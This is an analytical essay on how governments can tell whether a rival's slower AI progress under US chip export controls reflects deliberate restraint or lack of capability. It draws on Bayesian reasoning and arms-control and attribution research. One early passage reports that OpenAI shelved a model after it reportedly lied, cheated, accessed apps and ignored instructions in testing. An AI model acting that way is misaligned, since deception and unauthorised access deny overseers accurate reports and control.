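# Telling deliberate AI restraint from lack of capability under export controls

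## What counts as restraint, and what do chip controls restrict?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government watches how fast the other country's companies improve their models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced chips. When Chinese progress slows, American officials therefore have to judge whether China chose to slow down or lacked the means to go faster. Chinese officials face a similar problem when American progress slows, because American companies may hold a model back for safety, financial or strategic reasons, or because it does not work.

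Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show how hard it is to tell restraint from lack of capability. Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same person expected new US limits on overseas computing to delay the launch further. But Z.AI had just released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones, so an outsider could suppose that GLM-5.5 had become less urgent.

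In September OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That may be the full explanation, but OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it may have lost little by skipping this one. The model also reportedly ignored instructions in testing, which would make it a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

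### Restraint and constraint

Restraint is choosing to develop or use less advanced AI than one could. A constraint is a limit, such as a shortage of chips, money, power or know-how, that stops an actor from going faster regardless of what it wants. A company shows no restraint if it trains the largest model its chips allow, even if that model is modest, but it may be showing some if it leaves chips idle.

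Many real cases mix restraint and lack of capability. OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold, and in that respect it showed restraint. But it also lacked the know-how to make the model behave well enough in time.

The definition of restraint does not depend on motive. A firm has chosen to go slower whether it delays a model because customers will not pay for it or because it fears an accident. A rival will still care about the motive, since a firm that is waiting for customers will speed up as soon as the market improves.

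Tacit restraint is a narrower idea that includes motive. Without a stated agreement, each side holds back in some respect because it expects the other to do the same, and continues for as long as the other seems to be doing so. This depends on each side recognising that the other is slowing down by choice. If Washington attributes a Chinese pause to a lack of chips, it sees no restraint to reciprocate. If it mistakes a chip shortage for restraint and slows down in return, it makes a concession to a rival that will accelerate once the chips arrive.

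The attribution problem is that it is hard to tell from slow progress alone whether restraint or constraint caused it. Beijing faces this problem when judging American companies as much as Washington does when judging Chinese ones, although the likely constraints differ.

### What a state can be slow in

A claim that a country is holding back on AI is incomplete unless it specifies which activity the country is limiting. The most familiar such activity is training larger models. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. If a country's developers stop increasing their training compute, their models will tend to fall behind frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, though better methods can close part of the gap.

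The decision to release a model is separate from the decision to train it. OpenAI declined to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, but withholding a model does not erase it or what the company's researchers learned by building it. A country could stop releasing new models and continue training them.

Military and cyber use is also separate, and harder to observe. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, listed the uses that worry it in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). They include military planning, logistics, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. A year later the bureau added developing cyberweapons. None of these uses requires a public product. An army can build an older model into its planning software while a company is still testing the newest one, and outsiders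 can't learn this from release dates.

A government may also stop its companies from buying chips that a foreign seller is willing and allowed to supply. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites reports that Beijing has approved some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys Chinese ones. Such a policy slows purchases now to build up a domestic chip industry, which could allow faster training later, so a government that wants the largest possible models could still adopt it.

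Restraint in one of these activities is therefore weak evidence of restraint in the others. A state might even hold back only in the activities its rival can observe.

### Who does the choosing

In both the United States and China, companies build the models and governments set limits on what they may do. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra did not bind its American competitors, and the US government did not make it. Z.AI is likewise one of several Chinese developers, and if it delays a model while another releases a stronger one in the same month, China as a whole has not slowed. A company's delay amounts to state policy only if the government ordered or encouraged it, or could have prevented it and chose not to.

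Firms and governments may also want different things. Tang and Tran expect that Chinese companies short of computing power will press for more foreign chips, while regulators in Beijing seem intent on managing how many come in. The shortage that constrains these companies is therefore at least partly the state's choice.

American officials have reasons to blur this distinction. Beijing pursues a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on commercial technology. When the bureau tightened its rules in December 2024, it restricted 140 more organisations, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies that it described as acting at Beijing's behest. An official used to treating Chinese chip companies as arms of the state will probably treat Chinese AI developers the same way, and so attribute a model's delay to the Chinese state.

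### Why chips matter for training and for serving users

Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. These chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running the finished model to answer users, called inference, also takes chips. Inference requires more chips as the number of users and the length of their tasks grow.

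The US controls affect both training and running AI models. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the initial round as covering chips for both uses and the equipment for making them. A shortage can therefore show up at either stage. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites an analyst who attributes both a delayed model at Tencent and slower growth in Alibaba's computing rental business to the curbs.

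A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between training new models and serving customers. If it assigns more chips to paying customers, its next model arrives later. The company chose that delay, but with more chips it would not have had to make the choice. An outsider who sees only the late model does not know how the company divided its chips.

### The controls from 2022 to January 2026

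The export controls that matter for AI are US rules that forbid supplying China with advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related computing access, or require a licence to do so. Before 2022, the United States mostly aimed these controls at particular companies. The first Trump administration, for example, added firms such as the telecoms manufacturer Huawei to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom many exports need a licence (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

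On 7 October 2022 the bureau went further and restricted sales of high-end chips, and the equipment to make them, to China as a whole. The rule also applied to foreign manufacturers. According to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, the rule could attempt to stop China from using, making or developing such chips at all because every high-end chip in the world had some connection to the United States and China had no domestic substitute of equal quality.

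Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, now needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips in China, so it made versions for that market that fell just below the limits. In these versions, the A800 and H800, it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

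The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. It stopped using link speed as a test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the earlier performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", which is processing power relative to chip size. It also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so that foreign subsidiaries could not buy on their behalf. The controls were extended to more types of chipmaking equipment as well. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with fewer processing cores but fast memory, better suited to serving users than to training.

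The next large step, in December 2024, targeted China's ability to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The bureau called this memory critical to both training and inference. Unlike limits on finished chips, which reduce what a Chinese company can buy this year, limits on tools and memory reduce what Chinese factories can supply in later years, so their effect on AI is delayed and harder to date.

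The US both tightened and loosened its chip controls during 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule to curb Chinese access to computing power through third countries, and the Trump administration rescinded it. The new administration required a licence for the H20, then in August approved its sale on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025, according to the legal news site JD Supra, that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously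 presumed they would refuse such licences, but now judge each application on its merits. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

Tang and Tran cite estimates that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year, and that the H20, previously the best chip China could legally buy, is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. Washington was prepared to permit that many sales, but actual deliveries also depended on Beijing. Even so, Chinese developers faced different limits in early 2026 than in 2024, and a delay that looks forced under the 2024 rules might look more like a choice under the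 2026 rules.

### Ways round a shortage

Chips inside China are an incomplete measure of what Chinese developers can do, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability with far less computation than was needed to create that ability.

The other main route is overseas computing access. A Chinese company rents time on advanced chips in a foreign data centre, and because the chips never enter China, rules on shipments don't cover them. Tang and Tran call this a path of least resistance for restricted companies, and the US government moved to narrow it in November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both the government and American AI companies clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers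 have long relied on. Private companies' security measures can therefore constrain China further without any change in the law.

### What the controls are for

American officials have said openly that they mean to slow China down. Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). CSIS's *Seismic Shift* interpreted the measures that followed as an attempt to dramatically slow, if not freeze, Chinese development.

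The bureau has usually stated its aim in military terms. In its 2023 announcement, it described a clear focus on military applications. In December 2024, it said its two primary objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change the future of warfare and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. Despite the military framing, the controls also slow civilian work, because the same chips train both chatbots and targeting systems.

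The reopening of H200 sales made the purpose of the controls less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The rule still cites the need to maintain US technological superiority, and its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Tang and Tran conclude that Washington has not settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. If the aim is to cap or slow it, a Chinese slowdown is what the policy was meant to produce, so an official in Washington who sees one can attribute it to the controls before looking at any evidence that it was deliberate.

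## Why do choosing to go slower and being unable to go faster look alike?

A Chinese AI slowdown would probably look much the same to an official in Washington whether chip controls caused it or China chose it. In either case, the official would see late models and training runs that stop growing. Simple arithmetic shows why, and what an observer would have to know to tell the difference.

### The smaller of two numbers

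Suppose an observer scores a country's AI progress as a single number, its pace, which could be the yearly growth in its training compute. Let x stand for the pace the country would choose if nothing prevented it, and K for its capacity ceiling, the fastest progress it could make with the resources it has. The country won't go faster than it wants to and can't go faster than its ceiling, so the pace the observer sees, y, is the smaller of the two:

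y = min(x, K)

When a country's actual pace, y, is below the fastest pace it could manage, K, then y is the pace it chose. The difference between K and y is its slack. When y equals K there is no slack, and an observer learns only that the pace the country wanted, x, is at least K, so it may have wanted to go exactly that fast or ten times as fast.

Statisticians call such an observation censored because it gives only a lower bound on the quantity of interest. UCLA's *Tobit Models*, a teaching page on statistics, gives the example of American cars in the 1980s, when federal law stopped speedometers from showing more than 85 miles per hour. A reading of 85 meant only that the car was going at least that fast. The driver knew where the dial ended, but someone judging a rival's AI programme has to estimate the corresponding limit, K, and so may not know whether a given observation is censored.

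Economists have the same difficulty with markets in which prices do not balance supply and demand. Jaffee and Fair showed in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* (1972) that the quantity traded in such a market need not equal the quantity people wanted to buy or sell. In *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, Nelson and Maddala (1974) treated the quantity traded as the smaller of demand and supply and tried the method on housing starts. Builders may start few houses because few people want them or because the builders can't build more. One of their models uses the direction of price changes to tell which explanation applies, since a rising price suggests that buyers want more than sellers offer. For AI, the equivalent might be the price Chinese firms pay to rent advanced chips, although that also moves with demand in the rest of the world.

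### How accurately must an observer know the ceiling?

Suppose a country keeps a pace of 80 when it could reach 100, so it is holding back by 20 points. One foreign observer estimates that the country's maximum pace is between 70 and 130. The observer can rule out anything below 80, because the country is already going that fast, but the maximum could be exactly 80, so the country may be going as fast as it can. Another observer, with better information, puts the maximum between 90 and 110 and can therefore conclude that the country is holding back by at least 10 points.

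If an observer's range extends a distance e on either side of the true ceiling K, the lowest ceiling the observer has to consider is K − e. Restraint is visible only if K − e is greater than y, so the error in estimating capacity, e, must be smaller than the restraint, K − y. Here the restraint is 20, so it is visible with an error of 10 but not with an error of 30.

If a country starts cautiously and slows by only 5 points, to 95, even the better-informed observer will miss the slowdown. A larger cut would be easier to recognise, but would leave the country further behind if its rival did not respond.

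An observer can also mistake a lack of capability for restraint. Suppose the true ceiling is 80 and the country is doing all it can, but a foreign agency puts the ceiling between 90 and 110 because it has counted chips that were delivered but never installed. The agency will report restraint with some confidence, and its government may slow down to reciprocate restraint that never happened.

Now suppose new export controls lower the ceiling from 100 to 70. The country that wanted a pace of 80 falls to 70. It is going as fast as it can, so it is no longer practising restraint, though it may be as willing as before to stop at 80. A country that wanted a pace of 200 would also go at 70.

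A government may not avoid this problem by responding to its rival's pace and ignoring the cause. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a political science article, used computer simulations of arms races to study such strategies, including a reciprocal one in which a state matches its rival's last increase or decrease. Reciprocity works by giving the rival a reason to choose differently, which assumes that the rival's choices affect its pace. With a ceiling of 70, they may not. If an American slowdown persuaded China to lower the pace it wanted from 200 to 80, its actual pace would stay at 70. Washington would see no response and might conclude that its concession had failed.

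### How far should slow progress change an observer's mind?

Governments seldom have firm bounds on a rival's capacity. More often, an official has a rough estimate of how likely it is that the rival is holding back, and has to decide how much to revise it when progress slows. Once the official has stated some assumptions, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of that revision. The numbers here are illustrative.

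Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the rival is restrained, meaning here that it would keep to a slow pace even with capacity to spare. A restrained rival always looks slow, and so does an unrestrained rival under a binding constraint, meaning one tight enough to hold it to a slow pace. An unrestrained rival with spare capacity looks slow 10% of the time, because a training run fails or a launch slips.

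Of 1,000 rivals that fit this description, 200 would be restrained. If constraints never bind, 80 of the 800 unrestrained rivals look slow by accident. The official then sees 280 slow rivals, 200 of them restrained, so slow progress should raise the belief in restraint from 20% to about 71%. If a constraint binds half the time, 400 unrestrained rivals look slow because they have no choice, and 40 more look slow by accident. Then 200 of 640 slow rivals are restrained, or about 31%. If a constraint binds 90% of the time, the figure is about 22%, so the official learns almost nothing from seeing slow progress.

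| Chance that a constraint binds | Slow rivals that are restrained | Slow rivals that are unrestrained | Belief that a slow rival is restrained | Belief that it is restrained and could go faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 80 | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 200 | 440 | 31% | 16% |
| 90% | 200 | 728 | 22% | 2% |

The last column is lower because it excludes restrained rivals that also lack the capacity to go faster. These rivals would hold back even if they had the capacity. When a constraint binds 90% of the time, 180 of the 200 restrained rivals are in this position, so only 20 of the 928 slow rivals are both restrained and able to go faster. An official looking for restraint to reciprocate today should use the 2% figure, while one asking how the rival would behave if the controls ended should use the 22% figure.

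For other numbers, let p be the initial belief, c the chance that a constraint binds and a the chance that an unrestrained rival with spare capacity looks slow. The revised belief is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × (c + (1 − c) × a))

As c approaches 1, the result approaches p, so officials who disagreed before the slowdown will still disagree after it. Suppose one official initially puts the chance of restraint at 10% and another puts it at 60%. If constraints never bind, slow progress should move them to 53% and 94%. If constraints bind 90% of the time, they move to only 11% and 62%. Each official's conclusion then depends mostly on what they already thought of the rival, which leaves plenty of room for psychological bias.

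### When one explanation weakens another

Psychologists call this pattern explaining away. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates it with a homeowner who finds the lawn wet and assumes the new sprinklers came on. The homeowner then reads that it rained overnight and becomes less sure. Rain doesn't stop sprinklers from working, but it is enough to explain the wet grass.

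In the example with 1,000 rivals, an official who learns for certain that a constraint binds should return to the original 20%, but go no lower. Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish this from discounting in the strict sense, where belief in the first cause drops below its starting point. Under these assumptions, if China is slow because it lacks chips, officials in Washington should not treat its slowness as evidence of what it wants, or conclude from the shortage that it must want to race.

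A binding constraint could be evidence of ambition if controls fell more often on unrestrained rivals. The calculation assumed that restrained and unrestrained rivals are equally likely to be short of chips, but in practice the United States may direct its controls at countries that it expects to race. If constraints bind half the time and all 500 constrained rivals are unrestrained, slow progress raises the belief in restraint to only 27%, and learning that a constraint binds cuts it to zero. Lowering the belief below its starting point would then be correct, provided that Washington had chosen its targets well.

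Lacking chips and preferring a slower pace could also make each other more likely. A government that cannot get chips may decide that going slower is wise, and one that wants to go slower may not try hard to get them. If all 200 restrained rivals were among the 500 constrained ones, observing slow progress would raise the estimated probability of restraint to 36%, even though none of the restrained rivals could go faster. Beijing's reported conditions on chip imports create this kind of link, because a choice about imports this year helps determine how fast China can go next year.

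In *When One Cause Casts Doubt on Another*, Morris and Larrick (1995) worked out when it is rational to let one cause weaken belief in another. This depends on how likely each cause was to begin with, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together and how many there are. Most combinations of assumptions justify some discounting, but the right amount varies and some justify none. They concluded that some reasoning earlier researchers had attributed to bias may be coherent given the reasoner's assumptions. Two analysts who disagree about a Chinese slowdown may therefore both be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about how restrictive the export controls are and whom they affect.

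The result also depends on how often developers are assumed to look slow by chance. If unrestrained developers with spare capacity looked slow 40% of the time instead of 10%, slow progress would raise the estimated probability of restraint to only 38%, even if no developers were constrained. AI progress is uneven, so one late model is weak evidence of restraint, but several years of unused capacity would be harder to explain as bad luck.

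### More than one ceiling

Discussion of China tends to concentrate on a single ceiling, the supply of chips. American export controls do not stop American companies from buying the best chips, so an observer in Beijing has to think about other limits, such as money, electric power and technique. The formula extends easily:

y = min(x, K for money, K for power, K for technique)

The lowest of these numbers limits how fast a company can go. Even with plenty of money and electricity, a company will be slow if its researchers do not know how to make the next model work.

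Several modest constraints can hide a deliberate choice almost as well as one severe constraint. Suppose each of the three constraints has a 30% chance of binding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one binds is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With the same starting belief as before, observing slow progress raises the probability of restraint to about 27%. It would rise to 40% if money were the only possible constraint.

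Ruling out just one constraint helps little. If Beijing established that American developers had all the electricity they needed, its belief that they were deliberately going slower would rise from 27% to 31%. It would reach 71% only if Beijing could rule out all three constraints. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty if the constraints tend to occur together, as money and electricity might, since a rich company can pay for its own generators.

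A shortage of money is also hard to tell from a decision not to spend it. A company that cannot raise funds for a larger training run is unable to go faster, while one that has the funds but doubts that customers will pay for the result is choosing to go slower. From abroad, both look like a company that did not build a data centre. Even if Beijing established that an American company could have gone faster, it still would not know why the company didn't.

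The same formula matters for China when Washington loosens its controls. Removing one limit lets the pace rise only as far as the next limit allows. If chip sales resume, Chinese developers may still lack money or know-how, and American officials could mistake their continued slow progress for a choice to hold back.

### What would make restraint recognisable?

Tacit restraint requires a rival to notice that the other side is going slower than it could, and to understand why. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the classic account of how opponents manage this without talking. It defines tacit bargaining as bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible, so each side has to read the situation and the other's behaviour.

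Schelling's main example in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, written in 1960 and reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005, is nuclear testing. By 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing without signing anything. Neither had inspection rights, but Schelling thought each was probably holding off because it expected the other to resume if it did. Both had already tested many weapons, so neither could mistake the other's pause for an inability to test. In the terms used above, the observed pace was zero, and the ceiling was so far above zero that even a large error in estimating it would not have hidden the slack.

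Schelling argued that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind rather than in degree. In the Second World War, the two sides could settle on "no gas" because it was simple, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. With a complete halt, observers also don't need to estimate a country's capacity precisely, as long as the country has shown that it can do what it has stopped doing. Slower growth in training compute is a matter of degree, so it has neither advantage.

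Schelling added that a state which restrains itself in the hope of a response must make its purpose clear, or its rival will not recognise the restraint as a proposal. This is hard for a state that already faces a shortage, because its rival can attribute the slow pace to the shortage and has little reason to look for a proposal.

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) that helps in judging whether slow progress is hard to fake. As *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarises it, signals can be easy to send, while indices are behaviour that is too demanding or too integral to the actor to fake. A speech about responsible AI is an easy signal to send, but a long record of small training runs looks more like an index if outsiders can verify it.

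However, an index is only as useful as the observer's theory of what causes it. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, uses domestic unrest as an example. Leaders who believe that troubled governments start wars to distract their citizens will read unrest as a sign of aggression, while other leaders will ignore it. Slow AI progress has the same weakness. It may be a reliable index of the smaller of x and K, but the observer can't tell from it which of them is smaller.

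To show willingness in particular, a country needs a separating signal, an action that a restrained actor would take and an unrestrained one would not. The economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work in a 1973 model of education. Some workers produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A given amount of education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain qualification and 1 to everyone else. If getting the qualification takes effort worth 1.5 to the less productive workers and 0.75 to the more productive ones, only the more productive will get it, because it raises pay by 1. If it took no effort, both types would get it, which economists call pooling, and employers would learn nothing from it.

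Restraint can work like Spence's qualification when a country has capacity to spare. Leaving 20 points of capacity unused is a greater sacrifice for a country that badly wants to win than for one that would be content for both sides to go slowly. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this reasoning to relations between states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal must also involve enough sacrifice to be believed, but not so much that a state can't risk sending it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe one side of the debate as holding that benign states can always find such a signal. Offensive realists, the opposing school, think that states have to assume the worst about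 each other whatever signals they receive.

Neither school helps much when a country is already at the limit of its capability. Yarhi-Milo explains that an action requiring no sacrifice gives no credible information about an actor's plans, because benign and malign actors could take it equally easily. A country that lacks the chips to train a model gives up nothing by declining to train it, so observers can't tell from that decision whether the country would hold back if it had the chips.

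A constrained country also has a reason to claim it is holding back, since it gives up nothing by making the claim and might win a concession. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate efforts to slow an arms race. Imperfect intelligence corresponds to the error in estimating K. Problems of control arise in AI when a government wants restraint and its companies do not.

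Removing a constraint can therefore help reveal intentions. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) presents a formal model in which a declining power withdraws from a region, freeing a rising power to act there. A hostile rising power is more likely to do so, which makes leaving the region alone more credible evidence that a rising power is cooperative. Applied to chips, this suggests that Washington would learn more about China's intentions by lifting some export limits and watching what China did. The drawback is that if China did want to race, it would now have the chips.

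But Yoder uses another model, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, to argue that limited containment, short of war, can make a rising power's cooperation more credible. A hostile state that expects a large reward for appearing harmless will behave well for a long time to get it. If containment reduces the reward, the state has less reason to feign good intentions. Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, presents limited containment and the lifting of constraints as two ways to make a rising power reveal its type.

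These results are compatible as long as containment leaves the rising power with a real choice. Suppose a restrained country wants a pace of 80 and an unrestrained one wants 150. If containment caps the pace at 120, the unrestrained country goes at 120 and the restrained one at 80, so an observer whose estimate of the cap was off by less than 40 points could recognise the restraint. If the cap is 70, both countries go at 70, and the observer can't tell from their pace which one is restrained.

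## Which explanation do rivals tend to believe?

An official can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to revise a belief, but must still decide which causes of a slowdown to consider. Research in psychology and political science suggests that people choose among causes in fairly predictable ways, and that a government which restricts a rival's supplies will tend to attribute the rival's slowdown to the restrictions. Soviet military spending after the mid-1970s, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991 and Libya's disarmament in 2003 allow a rough check, because in each case foreign governments argued over whether an adversary had really held back, or why.

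### Pressure to act and pressure not to

*The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) summarises the psychologist Harold Kelley's research on how people explain events. His discounting principle is explaining away applied to motives, so a visible outside cause weakens belief in an inner one. If an employee praises the boss while the boss is listening, bystanders learn little about what the employee thinks. Under his augmentation principle, people give more weight to the actor's own wishes when the action went ahead despite risk or pressure, so an employee who criticises the boss to the boss's face probably means it.

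Both principles apply to an AI slowdown. A chip shortage weakens the case that a Chinese developer chose to slow down, but competition strengthens it, because a developer that falls behind loses customers and prestige. An observer who thinks mainly about the shortage will therefore see less restraint in a delay than one who thinks mainly about the competition. Officials in Washington wrote the chip rules and work with them every day, so they will probably think of the shortage first.

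What a country gains from delaying AI development depends on how its rivals explain the delay. Macmillan's psychology textbook *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* explains that a good action doesn't improve the actor's image when people attribute it to outside causes. It adds that people expect behaviour to recur when they attribute it to something stable. If Washington attributes a Chinese delay to a chip shortage, China therefore gains no goodwill, and Washington has no reason to expect further restraint.

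### Overestimating one's own influence

Robert Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that when others behave as a government wants, it overestimates how far they are responding to its own actions, and that when they behave badly, it usually blames their internal motives. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he listed overestimating one's influence among the common misperceptions.

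One of Jervis's examples comes from Russia after the revolution. Official and unofficial American representatives there protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions. When the Bolsheviks changed their position, the Americans thought this was largely their doing. Jervis gave two reasons for the error. People like to believe they have influence, and they know their own contribution to someone else's decision much better than they know the other contributions. The second reason would apply even to officials with no vanity. For example, an American export official knows which chips the rules blocked but may know nothing about an argument in Beijing over whether to buy them.

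The hypothesis also covers unwelcome behaviour. If China responded to new controls by investing heavily in its own chip factories and its progress then sped up, US officials would tend to attribute this to a long-standing ambition and overlook the part their own controls had played. Because they would credit the controls for slowdowns but not blame them for accelerations, they would seldom meet evidence that seemed to count against the controls.

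If China slowed down as a conciliatory gesture, hoping for a response, and Washington thought its own export controls had caused the slowdown, Washington would naturally conclude that the controls work and that it should tighten them.

The government making the gesture may not notice the misunderstanding. Jervis suggested that people who have spent a long time on a plan tend to think its message will be obvious to others, because they know what to look for. He cited a study by George Quester of the limits Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, tried to keep on bombing in the first eighteen months of the Second World War. Each side knew which targets it meant to spare and why it had made exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the enemy knew too. Neither side could bomb as accurately as it thought, so bombs fell on places the crews had meant to avoid.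 This lack of capability hid their restraint, as a chip shortage does, but made it look like aggression rather than weakness.

Two more of Jervis's hypotheses complicate the picture. He thought that governments see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are. An observer with this habit might see a plan behind several unrelated delays at Chinese companies, and so attribute them to choice rather than constraint. But Jervis also thought that governments tend to see others as more hostile than they are, so the observer might well conclude that the plan was concealment.

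Jervis was careful about calling any of this bias. He pointed out that a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can cast the same image on the eye, so someone looking with one eye and no other clues may guess wrong even with good eyesight. He also allowed that suspicion could be sensible even when it was usually mistaken, if wrongly trusting a hostile state would do much more damage than wrongly suspecting a friendly one. An American official could therefore accept that China may be holding back and still prefer to act as though it were not.

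### Can an adversary earn a reputation for restraint?

Jonathan Mercer's 1996 book *Reputation and international politics* gives reasons to doubt that others will come to expect restraint from a government that repeatedly holds back. Mercer, a political scientist, studied a series of crises before the First World War. He compared deterrence theory's prediction that states which stand firm become known for firmness with a prediction from social psychology, and concluded that a country's reputation is not worth fighting for.

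He argues that observers attribute an adversary's behaviour to its character when they dislike the behaviour and to its situation when they welcome it. If an adversary stands firm, they conclude that it is stubborn, but if it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice this time and may well stand firm next time. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but seldom one for lacking it.

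Mercer's argument about resolve in crises extends easily to restraint. Washington would welcome a slower Chinese AI programme, so American officials would attribute it to China's situation and be just as suspicious of the next slowdown. They would probably see their own side differently. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, notes in its account of Mercer's work that people attribute their own good behaviour to good character. A government that holds back for mixed reasons may remember mainly the generous ones and be annoyed when its rival mentions the others.

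*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* examined how militant Islamists perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards. It disputes Mercer's claim that a state does not gain a reputation for irresolution when the observer welcomes its behaviour. It also found that firm action did not earn the intervening powers a reputation for resolve, because the militants' motives biased how they explained it. On this evidence, an adversary's welcome behaviour can affect its reputation, but may give it a reputation for weakness. If Washington read a Chinese slowdown that way, it would attribute the slowdown to something inside China and still see no restraint to reciprocate.

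### What do leaders and intelligence agencies look at?

Most of these predictions concern the conclusions observers draw, but Yarhi-Milo asked which evidence they use. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and how the United States judged Soviet intentions during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

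She tested two standard theories against her own. The first is that observers infer an adversary's intentions from changes in its military strength. The second is that they rely on actions that involve real sacrifice or limit the adversary's future choices, such as joining a binding treaty or withdrawing from a war. Her own theory is that observers pay attention selectively. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and what impresses them personally, while intelligence agencies rely on what they measure best, usually weapons and troops.

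The Carter administration fits her theory well. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although the Soviet Union was building up its forces. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter came to see the Soviet Union as expansionist. Cyrus Vance, who had been more trusting from the start, called the invasion an aberration. The intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions in these years, but they all argued from estimates of Soviet strength.

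The Reagan case matters most here because it concerns an adversary that was offering restraint. In 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted cuts in intermediate-range missiles that were larger on his own side. In early 1988 he announced a withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that summer he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. Reagan and his secretary of state George Shultz concluded in 1988 that Soviet intentions had changed. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until late 1987, never reached that conclusion. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

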